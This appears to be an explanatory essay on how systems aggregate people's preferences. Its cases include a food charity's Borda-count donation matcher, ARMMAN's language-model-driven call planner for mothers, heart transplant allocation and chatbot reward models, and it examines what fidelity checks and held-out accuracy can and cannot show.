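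In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people involved with the charity design a rule for matching donations to recipients. They began with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The other eight left early because their schedules or jobs changed, but the final rule still included models of them.

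Participants could build a personal model in two ways. In the first, they answered 40 to 50 questions, each asking them to choose between two imaginary recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then learned how much weight they gave each factor, using the same statistical model as the Moral Machine system. In the second, participants wrote a scoring rule that set how many points each factor should earn. Writing a rule made some of them rethink, and 13 then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the program could relearn their weights.

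When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks all the eligible organizations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. The system shows the top twelve to an employee, who makes the final decision. Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organizations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times as much voting power as a participant from a recipient organization and eight times as much as a donor. Participants had a say in these weights, which is more than most designers offer. But the designers still had to decide how much each participant's suggestion would count, and by averaging the suggestions they counted them equally.

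### Why the charity used the Borda count

The charity's system has few voters and several seconds to decide, so it can run each voter's model separately instead of averaging the models, and the choice of voting rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues propose choosing a rule that gives the same result on the predicted rankings as it would on people's true rankings, even when some predictions are wrong.

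They use the Mallows model, a standard statistical model of errors in rankings. In effect, it puts each pair of options in the right order with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, where a smaller $\phi$ means fewer errors, and starts again if the resulting orderings contradict one another. Researchers usually apply it to a single correct ranking that all the voters perceive imperfectly, as in Condorcet's theorem. Here the mathematics is the same, but each voter has a separate true ranking, which is that voter's own preferences, and the errors come from the learning program.

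Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count is robust to these errors. If one option's average score is far enough above another's, the chance that the predictions will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that always follow consistent head-to-head majorities lack this robustness.

The example of the nine stakeholders shows why, since B beats A by only one vote. Suppose the program wrongly predicts that one person who ranks C over B over A would rank C over A over B. A now beats B by five votes to four, B still beats C, and C still beats A, so the head-to-head contests form a cycle and produce no winner. The Borda scores change only slightly, to 11 for B, 9 for A and 7 for C, and B still wins.

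This gives designers a reason to choose a rule without having to decide which one is fairest. But it applies only when the ballots are predictions, and it assumes that the program's errors for different people are independent. If the models all leave out the same thing, such as whether a food pantry has a working refrigerator, they will tend to be wrong about the same decisions. The models may also be less accurate than the average of about 90 per cent that Kahng and colleagues assumed. In the later test by Lee and colleagues, the learned models of the 14 participants with complete results had an average accuracy of about 83 per cent.

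Robustness also concerns fidelity, so a robust rule may still choose an option that does people much less good than another would. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies large groups whose choices follow their interests imperfectly. It finds that the best option gives at most $\beta(1+e^{-\beta})/(1-e^{-\beta})$ times the total benefit of the Borda winner, where $\beta$ measures how closely choices follow interests. This limit is about 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and 5.1 when it is 5. It rises with $\beta$ because rankings record which option a person prefers, but not by how much.

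### Did participants recognize their models?

Lee and colleagues checked each model with the person it represented, which would have been impossible with 1.3 million website visitors. They asked each participant to answer 50 new comparisons, then showed them their learned model and their written rule under neutral labels. The researchers and the participant went through every case where the two models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Ten of the fifteen participants chose the learned model and five chose the rule they had written.

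The test could detect real failures. Learned models correctly predicted between 56 and 94 per cent of a participant's new answers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The written rules averaged about 78 per cent. Four of the people who preferred their written rules said those rules weighed the factors better. For instance, a learned model might give steadily more points to larger organizations when the participant thought size was irrelevant.

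The session also showed that it can be unclear which of a person's judgements a model should match. One participant from a recipient organization chose a rule that predicted 76 per cent of his answers over a learned model that predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices. An employee of the charity found that the comparisons made her think about travel time, whereas writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. She chose the learned model because it matched what she considered important in practice. Judged by predictive accuracy alone, only his choice was a mistake, but both participants had reasons for their choices. Only they could say which answers expressed their values, and a designer who had used only one method would not have known that there was a choice to make.

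### Did they think the process was fair?

All the participants who discussed it said that including several groups made the rule seem fairer and increased their trust in it. Many also sympathized more with the charity because they had seen how hard the decisions were. These are signs of perceived legitimacy, which Lee and colleagues were trying to improve and which should matter to a charity that relies on volunteers.

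Perceived fairness is weaker evidence about whether the process was actually fair. Participants generally liked the Borda count, but three struggled to think of an alternative, so their approval is little evidence about whether another rule would have been better. One donor trusted the rule partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers. Participants had also spent hours building the system, which probably made them less critical of it.

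A volunteer in her twenties had more mixed views. She considered the rule fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much thought into their models as she had. Her interview illustrates the distinction between legitimacy and correctness, since she accepted the procedure but thought its most powerful voters were wrong.

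### What would have happened to the food?

For the third check, Lee and colleagues ran the rule on 1,760 donations the charity had received over five months in 2018 and compared the results with the choices employees had actually made.

| | Employees' choices | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index, where 0 is equal and 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
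| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

This check depends much less on what the participants thought of the rule, because it measures distances and deliveries. The charity had worried that a more even distribution would mean longer drives. If median distance had risen to ten miles, the check would have shown it even if the participants approved of the rule. But the check was a simulation, so no volunteer had to agree to a trip and no food pantry had to accept the food.

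However, travel time, poverty and past donations were among the factors in the participants' own models, so a rule built from those models was likely to do well on these measures. The result shows that the rule could improve on the employees' choices on several of them at once, which nobody could have known from the models alone. It does not show that these were the right things to measure. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so a lottery would have done better than the participants' rule if equality between organizations were the only aim.

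The people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients of the recipient organizations usually don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them for privacy reasons. Staff of those organizations spoke for them instead. Staff are a sensible substitute on questions about logistics, but a client might know that the fresh produce arrives too late in the day to cook, or that a pantry's opening hours exclude people with jobs. None of the three checks would have revealed either problem. The participants were also almost all white, which Lee and colleagues attribute to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more widely.

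### Choices that are not on the menu

Both systems ask people to choose among options someone else has defined. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) criticizes this kind of participation and names the Moral Machine and food charity projects among its examples. Its own case is San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy their rankings as fully as possible.

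The district wanted diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools, but the system made segregation worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign it. Families' rankings partly reflected what they could manage, since a parent without a car could not realistically choose a distant school that no bus served. An advisory council of African American parents wanted better programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, which parents could not ask for by ranking the existing schools. The schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

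That last point is a serious problem for fidelity checks. An assignment that gave every family its first choice would have passed such a check perfectly and still failed to meet goals the district had held for over forty years. Officials could see the failure because they also measured the mix of pupils in each school, which did not depend on treating the rankings as the standard. Someone who thinks parental choice matters more than integration could reject that measure, but would have to argue the case.

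The same criticism applies especially to the Moral Machine, where a visitor who thought that cars should drive more slowly near crossings, so that fewer dilemmas arose, had no way to say so. It applies less to the charity, where the researchers took their list of factors from earlier interviews with the people involved and let participants write their own rules. The researchers did leave out the type and address of each organization, because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and invite biased answers. This may well have been right, but Kim and colleagues would call it an ethical choice made before anyone voted.

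Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting people's preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources, and they cite the charity's project as an example. They also recommend the project's practice of asking people about the factors in a decision as well as the result. For schools, they would add public discussion, which could change the options before anyone ranks them.

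Lee and colleagues hoped to let people comment online on the choice of factors, stakeholders and measures of success. They recognized that wider participation could bring in socially unacceptable views, and they suggested limiting democratic control to what principles shared by everyone would allow. Someone would then have to decide which principles those are, and the study's participants could not have decided that for the clients, who had not been asked.

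## A health programme's call planner and its choice of reward function

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends weekly automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers from low-income communities. Many women stop listening. Health workers phone some of them to encourage them to continue, but there are far too few workers to call everyone. Researchers have built a planner that chooses whom to call, and other systems that rewrite the planner's reward function when staff want to prioritize a group. The food charity held a Borda vote among learned models of people, whereas these systems take their preferences from a sentence that a health worker types.

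### Whom to call this week

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) simulates 2,100 beneficiaries, of whom health workers can call 210 each week for 12 weeks. It treats the choice of whom to call as a restless bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler with few coins must choose which of many slot machines (one-armed bandits) to play. In the restless version, every machine keeps changing even when nobody plays it. Here each woman takes the place of a machine. In any week she is either engaged with the messages or not, and she may switch by the following week even without a call, but a call changes the odds.

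Calling a more engaged woman can do more good than calling the least engaged one, because the call may raise her chance of listening by more. Suppose a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 10 to 15 per cent, and another's from 40 to 80 per cent. Finding the exact best plan for thousands of women over many weeks is too hard, so the planner uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. For each woman, it calculates how much extra reward for not calling her would make calling and not calling equally good. It then selects the 210 women with the highest figures to be called.

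By default, the planner counts one point for every week that any woman is engaged. If staff triple the points for older women, those women's index figures also triple, which moves the women up the list. Other women then miss a call because the number of calls stays the same.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that planners of this kind have reduced drops in engagement by about 30 per cent in real use. That result depends on whether women listened to the calls, so it could have shown that the planner was failing. The systems that rewrite the reward function have run only in simulation.

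### From a request to a line of code

The Decision-Language Model, a system by Behari and colleagues, uses Google's language model Gemini Pro. A user types a request such as "slightly focus on those who speak Hindi", and Gemini writes several possible reward functions, each a single line of code. The system simulates the calls each function would lead to and shows Gemini which groups of women would be engaged. Gemini then picks the function that seems to fit the request best and uses it as a starting point for another attempt.

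To test this, Behari and colleagues wrote a reward function for each of 16 requests and called it the ground truth. They scored every plan by the function for its request, on a scale where calling women at random scores 0 and a planner trained on the researchers' function scores 1. The Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93, and the default planner, which gives nobody priority, averaged 0.57.

The test can detect a program that doesn't fit a request, provided the researchers interpreted the request correctly. In one request, they asked for low-income women, defined as the bottom 12.5 per cent of the income distribution. Their code gave extra points to women with incomes of 0 to 5,000, but none to women in a separate category labelled "no income". That label may mark missing answers, but if it doesn't, the ground truth left out the poorest women. In another request, they asked for priority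 for "impoverished" younger mothers and told Gemini to combine age with education. Their code selected young women who could not read, whatever their income. A program that used income instead would have scored lower, though many people would think it matched the word "impoverished" better.

Some requests were ambiguous. The researchers took "technically challenged" women to mean those whose husband or family owned the phone, while one of Gemini's reward functions also included illiterate women and women who took calls in the evening. Behari and colleagues accept that a person may have to decide what such a request means, and they expect health experts to monitor which groups benefit.

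### Clauses as voters

Requests to prioritise two groups cause a further problem. If a health worker asks for priority for low-income women and for older women, each call to a woman in only one group is a call that the other group doesn't get. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model handled this trade-off unpredictably. It sometimes favoured one group heavily, and sometimes chose a reward function when another candidate was better for both groups.

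Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, takes the final choice away from the language model. It works in three steps:

1. Generate. Gemini writes four candidate reward functions in each of five rounds, which gives 20 candidates.
2. Score. A scorer rates every candidate separately on each clause of the request. In the main version, the system first creates a reward function for that clause alone. It then simulates the candidate's plan and measures how much more reward the plan earns by that function than the default plan does.
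3. Select. A social welfare function, which the user chooses in advance, turns each candidate's scores into one overall score, and the highest wins.

Verma and colleagues compare three welfare functions. The utilitarian rule adds the scores, the Nash rule multiplies them, and the egalitarian rule uses only the lowest. The three rules can each rank a different candidate first, as they do here.

| Scores on the two clauses | Sum (utilitarian) | Product (Nash) | Lowest (egalitarian) |
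|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |
| 7 and 3.8 | 10.8 | **26.6** | 3.8 |

All three rules belong to one family. For $l$ clauses with scores $s_1,\dots,s_l$, the overall score is

$$f_p=\left(\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the Nash rule, and as $p$ approaches negative infinity, it approaches the egalitarian rule. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to the clause that does worst. In the example, the third candidate wins for every $p$ between about −0.67 and 0.95.

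The voters in this scheme are the clauses of a request, not the women or the health workers. The egalitarian rule therefore protects the clause with the lowest score, not necessarily the woman with the worst prospects. A clause about twenty women counts as much as a clause about a thousand. Repeating a clause in other words gives it a second vote. If the health worker in the example restated the second clause, the utilitarian winner would change from the first candidate to the second. Users can also openly weight clauses differently, and Verma and colleagues suggest extending the system to requests from several people.

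The utilitarian and egalitarian results both depend on the scale of the scores. Utilitarian results have the same problem when designers add up people's reward functions. If the scorer tripled every score on the second clause, the third candidate would win under the egalitarian rule, but the Nash winner would stay the same. Verma and colleagues reduce this problem by expressing each simulated score as a percentage change from the default plan.

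### What the tests measured

The main test used 12 requests, each combining high or low values of two features. Verma and colleagues ran each request on 15 simulated populations in each of two domains. One domain was wholly artificial, with features named A, B and C. The other used the age, income, education and past listening of real ARMMAN beneficiaries. But ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate reliably what a call achieves, so the researchers simulated those effects. If calls help some groups less than the simulation assumes, the tests would not show it.

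The system already had a score for every candidate on every clause, but Verma and colleagues chose not to use those scores for evaluation because the rival methods had no access to them, which would have made the comparison unfair. The scores could also hide an error in the reward function. In a sample that the researchers print, the request is to focus on young mothers, but Gemini's function rewards engagement among women with feature 7, which the accompanying list defines as having finished grades 6 to 9 at school. Someone may have renumbered the list for publication. But if Gemini did make this mistake when writing the function for a clause, the system would score every candidate by the wrong function, and its scores would still look excellent.

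Verma and colleagues instead measured how much engagement changed, compared with the default plan, in the groups named in the request. They defined "low" and "high" as the most extreme category, so "low income" meant the lowest of seven income brackets. They also repeated the analysis with the two or three most extreme categories. The figures below are percentage changes for the ARMMAN-based domain. "Combined" is the sum of the changes for the two groups, and "worse-off" is the smaller of the two changes.

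| Method | Worse-off group, one category | Combined, one category | Combined, two categories | Combined, three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | −5.3 | 6.2 | −0.5 | −8.7 |
| New system, utilitarian | 2.2 | 21.5 | 10.6 | −3.4 |
| New system, Nash | 2.1 | 20.6 | 10.2 | −4.4 |
| New system, egalitarian | 2.1 | 11.5 | 7.9 | −0.4 |

The new system beat its predecessor under every interpretation, which is why Verma and colleagues describe the trends as very similar. But whether it helped the groups at all depends on the interpretation. With three categories, women in the named groups listened less than they would have if nobody had asked to prioritize them. This may be partly because three categories can include nearly everyone. In one of the researchers' simulated populations, women in the lowest three income brackets accounted for about 85 per cent of all engagement.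 The default plan already maximizes total engagement, so it is hard to improve on for a group that large.

Measured by actual engagement in the simulation, the worse-off group gained 2.1 per cent under the egalitarian rule and 2.2 per cent under the utilitarian one, a difference well within the margin of error. A user who picked the egalitarian rule to protect that group would, on average, have gained nothing by it in this domain. The system's own scores could not have shown this, because the egalitarian rule always chooses a candidate that scores at least as well on the worse clause as any other. In the artificial domain, the egalitarian rule did slightly better than the utilitarian one, but the worse-off group still lost engagement under both.

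A version of the system that uses less compute replaces each candidate's simulated score with a rating from 1 to 5 by Gemini. It did much worse than the full system, and with the Nash rule it also did worse than the Decision-Language Model on the ARMMAN-based data.

### Side effects

Giving one group priority can take calls away from people the request didn't mention. In one simulation, favouring low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women. Users of the new system can add clauses asking it to keep the distribution of engagement across other features unchanged. Verma and colleagues tested this on 18 requests, six with one part and 12 with two. They measured the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is based on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match another.

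| Method | Change for named groups (%) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8 | 0.30 |
| Decision-Language Model, also asked to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| New system | 13.1 | 0.32 |
| New system with added clauses | 15.4 | 0.10 |

Asking the older system to avoid shifts eliminated the gain and barely reduced the shift. The new system cut the shift by about two-thirds without any loss to the named groups. The last column uses the same distance the new system minimized when choosing a function, so a low figure there mostly confirms that the selection worked. The gain for the named groups is better evidence, because the system did not use that measure to choose a function.

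The test also could not find a shift in anything the data leave out. The planner has data only on each woman's age, income and education. Behari and colleagues note that ARMMAN does not collect information on caste or religion. This is a sensible protection for the women, but it means a plan could move calls from one caste to another without changing any of these figures.

Prioritising the named groups also reduced total engagement by 5.4 per cent on the ARMMAN-based data. When Verma and colleagues added a clause about keeping total engagement high, the loss shrank to 3.9 per cent, but the gain for the named groups fell from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent. The simulation can measure this trade-off but not whether it is worth making.

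### A guarantee that assumes true scores

Simulated scores are noisy, so the system may not pick the best candidate. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Suppose every clause has a true score $s$, and the scorer reports a figure $\tilde{s}$ that satisfies

$$\alpha s\le\tilde{s}\le\frac{s}{\alpha}$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The overall score of the chosen candidate then falls short of the best available by at most a fraction $1-\alpha^2$. With $\alpha=0.9$, the most a user can lose is 19 per cent.

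The proof uses two properties of the welfare functions. Raising a score never lowers the total, and multiplying every score by a number multiplies the total by that number (for the Nash rule, the total is the $l$-th root of the product). If the best candidate's true overall score is 100, noise can reduce its reported score to no lower than 90. Another candidate can win only if its reported score is at least 90. Noise can inflate a score by a factor of at most $1/0.9$, so the winner's true score is at least 81.

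But nobody can state $\alpha$ without knowing the true scores, and the true score for a clause such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries" depends on who counts as low-income. A plan may do well on one reading and badly on another. The theorem assumes that the correct reading is already settled, so it limits the damage from noise in the scorer but not from a mistaken idea of what the scorer should measure.

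The theorem also requires true scores above zero. Percentage changes from a default plan can be negative, and the assumption about noise then makes no sense. If the true score is −10 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the reported score would have to be at least −9 and at most −11.1, which is impossible. The Nash rule also fails with negative scores, because two losses multiply to a positive number. A candidate with scores of −3 and −4 would beat one with 2 and 3, by 12 to 6.

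The guarantee holds equally for all three rules, so it is no reason to prefer one of them. Choosing the wrong rule can do more harm than the noise in the scores. Suppose the scores are exact and the user picks the utilitarian rule, which selects the candidate with scores of 10 and 1. If fairness required protecting the lower-scoring clause, that choice is 80 per cent below the best available, because its lowest score is 1 when it could have been 5.

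### Twenty-six people and the allocation of hearts

Surveying people is one way to replace the clauses with voters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) does this for the rules that decide which patient in the United States receives a donated heart. Earlier studies often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues think such questions confuse means with ends, so they asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems. In one comparison, the second system had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities.

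Twenty-six people completed the survey, answering about 40 questions each. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to six aims, scaled everyone's weights to the same size and averaged them, which amounts to choosing the utilitarian rule. The scaling prevents people who answer more consistently from having extra influence, which they had in the Moral Machine system. On average, years of life gained received 37 per cent of the weight and survival on the waiting list received 28 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a policy to maximize the averaged score and tested it in a simulation based on real patients and donors from April to December 2019.

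| | Current US rules | Patient with most to gain | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
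| Average miles a heart travels | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score, as a share of the best possible with hindsight | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In the first of the study's two checks, each person answered ten further questions, and their estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. This is a fair test of whether the method had learned what that person wanted, and it could have failed. It does not test the average, which nobody had to approve.

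The second check, the score in the bottom row, is much closer to circular because the researchers trained the policy to maximize the same quantity they used to judge it. A score of 0.95 shows that the training worked on new patients. If the 26 people had cared only about distance, a successful policy would have sent hearts to nearby patients and could have scored just as well.

The other rows are more persuasive. The new policy does better than the current rules on five of the six aims, so almost anyone would prefer it unless they cared a great deal about distance. That conclusion hardly depends on the survey. The survey matters more when the new policy is compared with the one in the middle column, which always chooses the patient with most to gain. That policy produces slightly more life years and slightly more transplants within a year, while the new policy does more for disadvantaged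 and hard-to-match patients. Which one is better depends on the averaged weights, and these came from members of academic communities, more than half of whom had doctorates. Another 22 people began the survey and gave up. The life years are also statistical predictions, which both guide the policy and count towards its score, so an error in them could distort both.

### Equal influence over the decision

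*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* gives a numerical test of whose preferences shaped a decision. In its bandit problem, the machines are options rather than people, and a plan assigns a probability to each option. Each of the $N$ people controls $1/N$ of the probability, and all of that share must go to the options that person likes best.

If two people want option 1 and a third wants option 2, a plan that gives them equal influence picks option 1 two-thirds of the time. Always picking option 1 would give the highest total reward, and picking each option half the time would give everyone the same expected reward, but neither plan gives each person a third of the influence. The even split gets a fairness score of 5/6 because it falls short by half of one person's share, or 1/6. For the nine stakeholders, equal influence would mean choosing policy A with probability 4/9, B with 3/9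 and C with 2/9. These are the odds of drawing one stakeholder's name at random and following their first choice, so B's strength as a second choice would have no effect.

Giving people equal influence can greatly reduce the total reward. In one example from *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, option 1 gives the first person a reward of 1 and the second person nothing, while option 2 gives them 0.99 and 1. Equal influence requires choosing each option half the time. Compared with always choosing option 2, the first person gains 0.005 and the second loses 0.5. The paper treats such losses as acceptable in exchange for giving everyone a voice. It also proves that in some cases no plan with equal influence can also achieve the highest total reward, or the most equal rewards.

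In 7,776 artificial cases, the plans with equal influence scored 1.00 for procedural fairness because the researchers had built them to meet that definition. They also achieved 97 per cent of the highest possible total reward on average, which their design did not guarantee. Plans that maximized total reward averaged 0.78 for procedural fairness.

The paper's only example with real data is an odd choice. It treats 50 people's rankings of four items as preferences, but the rankings come from an earlier experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues, in which online workers ordered pictures by how many dots they contained. Because that task has a correct answer, someone who miscounted the dots made a mistake and has no claim to a share of the result. The plan would still get a perfect score for giving that person's ranking a fiftieth of the influence.

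Applying the test to ARMMAN's calls would also give a very different result from Behari and colleagues' scale. Suppose each of the 2,100 women would most like a call herself. Drawing 210 names at random every week would satisfy the requirement of equal influence, but this lottery scores zero by definition on their scale.

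## Human annotators and the held-out test of a reward model

ARMMAN's health workers can type out their priorities, but chatbot developers usually learn a reward function, called a reward model, from annotators' comparisons of pairs of responses. They then train the chatbot to score highly on this model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can greatly change how often the chatbot gives each response. Minor errors in the reward model can therefore have large effects.

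### Predicting the missing comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons withheld from its training. Its held-out accuracy is how often it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose, and guessing would be right half the time. Low accuracy can expose a model that has memorized its training data or is too simple to capture what annotators respond to. But the test measures only fidelity to the annotators, because the withheld comparisons come from the same people or from others recruited and instructed in the same way. If annotators prefer confident answers to correct ones, a reward model that has learned the same preference will pass.

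Developers also check the annotators, either by measuring how often they agree with one another or by comparing their choices with the developers' own. InstructGPT, a chatbot model that OpenAI described in 2022, is a well-documented early example. Coyne quotes its researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and set a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement with their own choices when selecting annotators.

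Selecting annotators this way makes later checks easier to pass. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates share the researchers' view of when a chatbot should refuse a request, and the other 40 fail the cutoff because they don't. The 60 will mostly agree with one another, and their choices will be easy for a reward model to predict, but neither result would be evidence that the 40 were wrong.

### Tests of reward models since 2025

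Held-out accuracy was still standard in 2026. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on legal questions, mainly measures how accurately they predict pairwise preferences. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model picked the response that people preferred in 74 per cent of coding comparisons, and a public one did so in 57 per cent. The test left out ties, so it could not show whether a model scores one response higher when people have no preference.

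AI judges now supply many of the labels. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one language model labelled 2,400 responses and three others labelled them again. About 92 per cent of the resulting preferences stayed the same and 1.2 per cent reversed. This agreement rules out most quirks of a single judge, but not a mistake that all four share. The same judge can also influence both the test and the training data. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the original version of RewardBench, a popular test, used GPT-4 to decide some of the right answers, which favoured reward models trained on preferences that GPT-4 had generated.

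*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) relies as far as possible on questions with right answers. Most of its 1,865 items ask a reward model to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The items cover facts, mathematics and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues chose accuracy over human preferences partly because preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety questions conservative where users might disagree. These choices make the answer key more reliable, but they also limit what we can learn from the test about contested values.

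Malik and colleagues also checked whether a high score predicts a better chatbot. Across 113 reward models, scores correlated strongly (0.87) with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each question. When they used 17 reward models to train chatbots, all the reasonably good ones led to similar results, but some top scorers did badly because they came from a different family of models than the chatbot. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for producing a good chatbot. Most of the tasks they used to judge the chatbots also had right answers, so this check could not detect a chatbot that handled disagreement between its users badly.

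One way to avoid disagreement among annotators is to state a preference in the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) does this and tests whether the reward model picks the response that fits the stated preference. Each item then has a right answer, but the test doesn't show whose preference a chatbot should follow when many people use it.

### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne argues that developers cannot choose a sensible check until they know which of three roles annotators play. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Evidence about an ordinary fact needs a different check from evidence about what a community thinks.

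| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Does agreement show success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response fits company policy? | Yes, with the designers or one another |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Yes, with one another |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | No |
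| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to say this? | No |

The roles also differ in when designers may overrule annotators. If annotators are only extending the designers' judgement, designers can correct them freely. If the annotators' labels are evidence, designers can reject them only if they have better evidence. If annotators have authority, designers have a reason to act on their decision even when they think it is mistaken.

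Statisticians usually adjust agreement scores for chance. If two annotators each label 90 per cent of replies harmless at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, a common score, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this case both are 0.82, so kappa is zero. A high kappa means that annotators are responding to something in common, though it may be the wrong thing, such as a confident tone.

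High agreement between annotators can be a bad sign when the community they represent is divided. Suppose 60 per cent of a town finds a joke offensive. Two residents picked at random will agree about it only 52 per cent of the time. A developer who dropped dissenters until agreement reached 95 per cent would have a less accurate picture of the town. A better check is to draw a second random sample and see whether it also splits about 60 to 40. When annotators have the authority to decide, the natural check is to audit how the developer chose them and whether it followed their decisions.

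Coyne calls it flatly inconsistent to combine the roles of extension and authority, because selecting annotators for agreement with the designers removes the independence that their authority requires. Matching the designers' opinion and tracking the truth are also different goals, so extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers want annotators to track the truth or the community's view. Evidence and authority can be compatible, as in Estlund's jury, whose verdict people have reason to respect both because of who the jurors are and because they tend to be right.

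OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's annotators to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that an annotator could reasonably wonder whether to judge harmlessness by OpenAI's standards, the community's or their own. Annotators' roles can blur in this way, and if they resolve the question differently, the data will mix answers to different questions. Coyne also warns about developers who keep control while saying that the public or independent experts decided, because responsibility for any harm then appears to shift away from the company.

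### Choosing a role before settling the philosophy

Coyne advises choosing the annotators' role by the kind of standard that applies. If the standard holds regardless of what anyone believes, as with a safe dose of a drug, annotators should give evidence. If a community's attitudes make up the standard, as he thinks they do for offensiveness, annotators should give evidence about those attitudes. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, designers should use the authority or extension role. He accepts that this is in effect a metaethical question, about what moral judgements are and whether any are true.

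Suppose developers must decide whether a chatbot should discuss how to arrange an assisted death. A developer who believes in moral facts might recruit people with good moral judgement and treat some disagreement among them as error, while one who doesn't would recruit a representative sample and count everyone's views. The developers would therefore have to settle whether moral facts exist before they could recruit anybody, and people who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about that too.

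Coyne's examples suggest a more workable test, in which developers ask whether the people affected by a question accept some way of settling it. He accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US presidential election, but he would still give the public authority over whether a chatbot should say who won, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. On political controversies generally, he says that either there is no objective fact or people reasonably disagree about it. Both sides of a dispute about a drug dose would usually accept a clinical trial, but there is no comparable method for settling disputes about assisted dying. The test lets developers proceed without deciding whether moral facts exist, much as Waldron does for legislation. They would still have to judge whose refusal to accept a method is reasonable, since some people reject clinical trials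 too.

Coyne also recommends separating qualities such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and collecting judgements of each in the way that suits it. This would prevent many confusions, but somebody must then decide how much each quality counts. Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority.

### Seventy per cent against thirty

Held-out accuracy can favour one method of aggregation, as a choice between two answers shows. Suppose 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit of welfare from getting answer X instead of answer Y, while the other 30 per cent lose 5. Suppose also that all users know which answer is better for them and choose it. Giving everyone X instead of Y changes average welfare by $0.7\times1-0.3\times5=-0.8$, so Y is better by 0.8 units per user.

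| | Reward model that scores X higher | Reward model that scores Y higher |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 70% | 30% |
| Average welfare compared with the other answer | 0.8 lower | 0.8 higher |

More annotators or a larger held-out set would not help, because the reward model that favours X predicts people's choices better. Scoring the model on its probabilities would not help either, because the best possible prediction is that 70 per cent will choose X, which corresponds to a reward 0.85 higher for X. Training may exaggerate the majority's advantage. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, it will give X 70 per cent of the time under one setting of the penalty, and almost 99 per cent of the time if the penalty is a fifth as strong.

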